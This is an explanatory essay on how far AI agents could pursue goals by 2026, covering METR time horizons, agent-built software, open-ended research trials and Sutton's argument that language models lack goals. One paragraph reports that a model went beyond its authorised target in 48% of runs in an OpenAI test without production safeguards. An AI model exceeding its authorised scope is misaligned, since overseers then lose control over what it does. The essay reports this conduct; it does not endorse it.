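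The research organisation METR gives models tasks with a clear goal, mostly in software, and leaves them to find the steps. It records how long skilled people take to do each task and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon.

If halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks of about seven minutes. A model with a long horizon can therefore still fail often. The horizon also refers to the time people need for a task, which may be very different from how long the model works.

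METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March reduced the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours", which it considers the limit of what its current tasks can reliably measure. The trend is strong evidence that models can find long sequences of steps for themselves in software, where a program can usually check the result, but weaker evidence about work without such checks.

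Anthropic's most striking example from November 2026 has the same limitation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. By Anthropic's account, the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies and helpers for eight days and produced a system that starts on a laptop, with windows, file storage and an installer. Nobody could have listed all the steps for it. But the source code of several operating systems is public, so the model had probably learned from many examples, and checking whether a computer starts is easy.

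Research is harder to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and their authors may have favoured their own approach, but the outcome suggests that in mid-2026 agents were better at carrying out experiments than at producing research that experts would accept.

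Agents in 2026 also used means that nobody had requested or authorised. OpenAI reports that in its own test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without production safeguards. GPT-6 Astra never did so in that test, but it might elsewhere.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton would not accept success on such tasks as enough. In September 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models don't have one. They learn to predict the next word of a text, which Sutton doesn't count as a goal because the prediction has no effect on the world. Somebody has already written the text, so a model's guess doesn't change it the way a chess player's move changes the position.

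He made a second argument about world models. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say, which is different from learning what would happen. He added that in ordinary conversation it receives nothing like a reward to indicate whether it has said the right thing, so it can't be surprised by the result and learn from it, as an animal does.

Patel replied that prediction is only the first stage of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. Since Sutton treats reward as the modern way to state a goal, his first argument doesn't apply to this stage. Sutton answered that solving maths problems is different from learning about the world, where an agent has to discover the consequences of its actions and can't calculate them from assumptions, as it can in maths.

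ARC-AGI-3 is a useful test of that answer. Its games are artificial, but a player can only find out what an unknown key does by pressing it. Astra wrote a program to compare its predictions with the screen, so it was checking predictions about what would happen in the game rather than about what a person would say. This is hard to reconcile with Sutton's second argument, at least for models trained and equipped like Astra.

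R1-Zero's training suggests that imitating people may also be what makes reinforcement learning possible. In an essay after the interview, Patel argued that the two methods complement each other. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued in October 2025 that animals don't learn everything from their own experience either, because evolution has already prepared their brains. He described training on text as a crude substitute for evolution.

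A goal can also come from the prompt. The instruction "Your goal is to win" was enough to make Astra explore, form a plan and revise it. Someone else supplied the goal, as was also true of AlphaZero. It is less clear how persistently a model pursues such a goal, and the older models that Everitt and colleagues tested often achieved less than they could have.

Sutton's argument about lasting learning is stronger. The numbers inside a model normally stay fixed while people use it, so what Astra learns about a game exists only in its notes and preserved reasoning. Without the preserved reasoning, its score drops by more than a third. A person, by contrast, will still remember something of the game a week after playing it. Patel accepted that this inability to learn on the job is a shortcoming.

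LeCun shares some of Sutton's doubts. In September 2026, he still maintained that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine *Alliancy*. He has long argued that text contains too little information about the physical world, and success in a small grid of coloured cells doesn't refute that.

Robots are a better test of his view. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for the previous version. Hindustan Times reports that this beat most systems built specifically to control robots. The result is some evidence against the view that a model trained largely on text can't handle physical tasks, but a simulator leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as worn parts and slippery surfaces.
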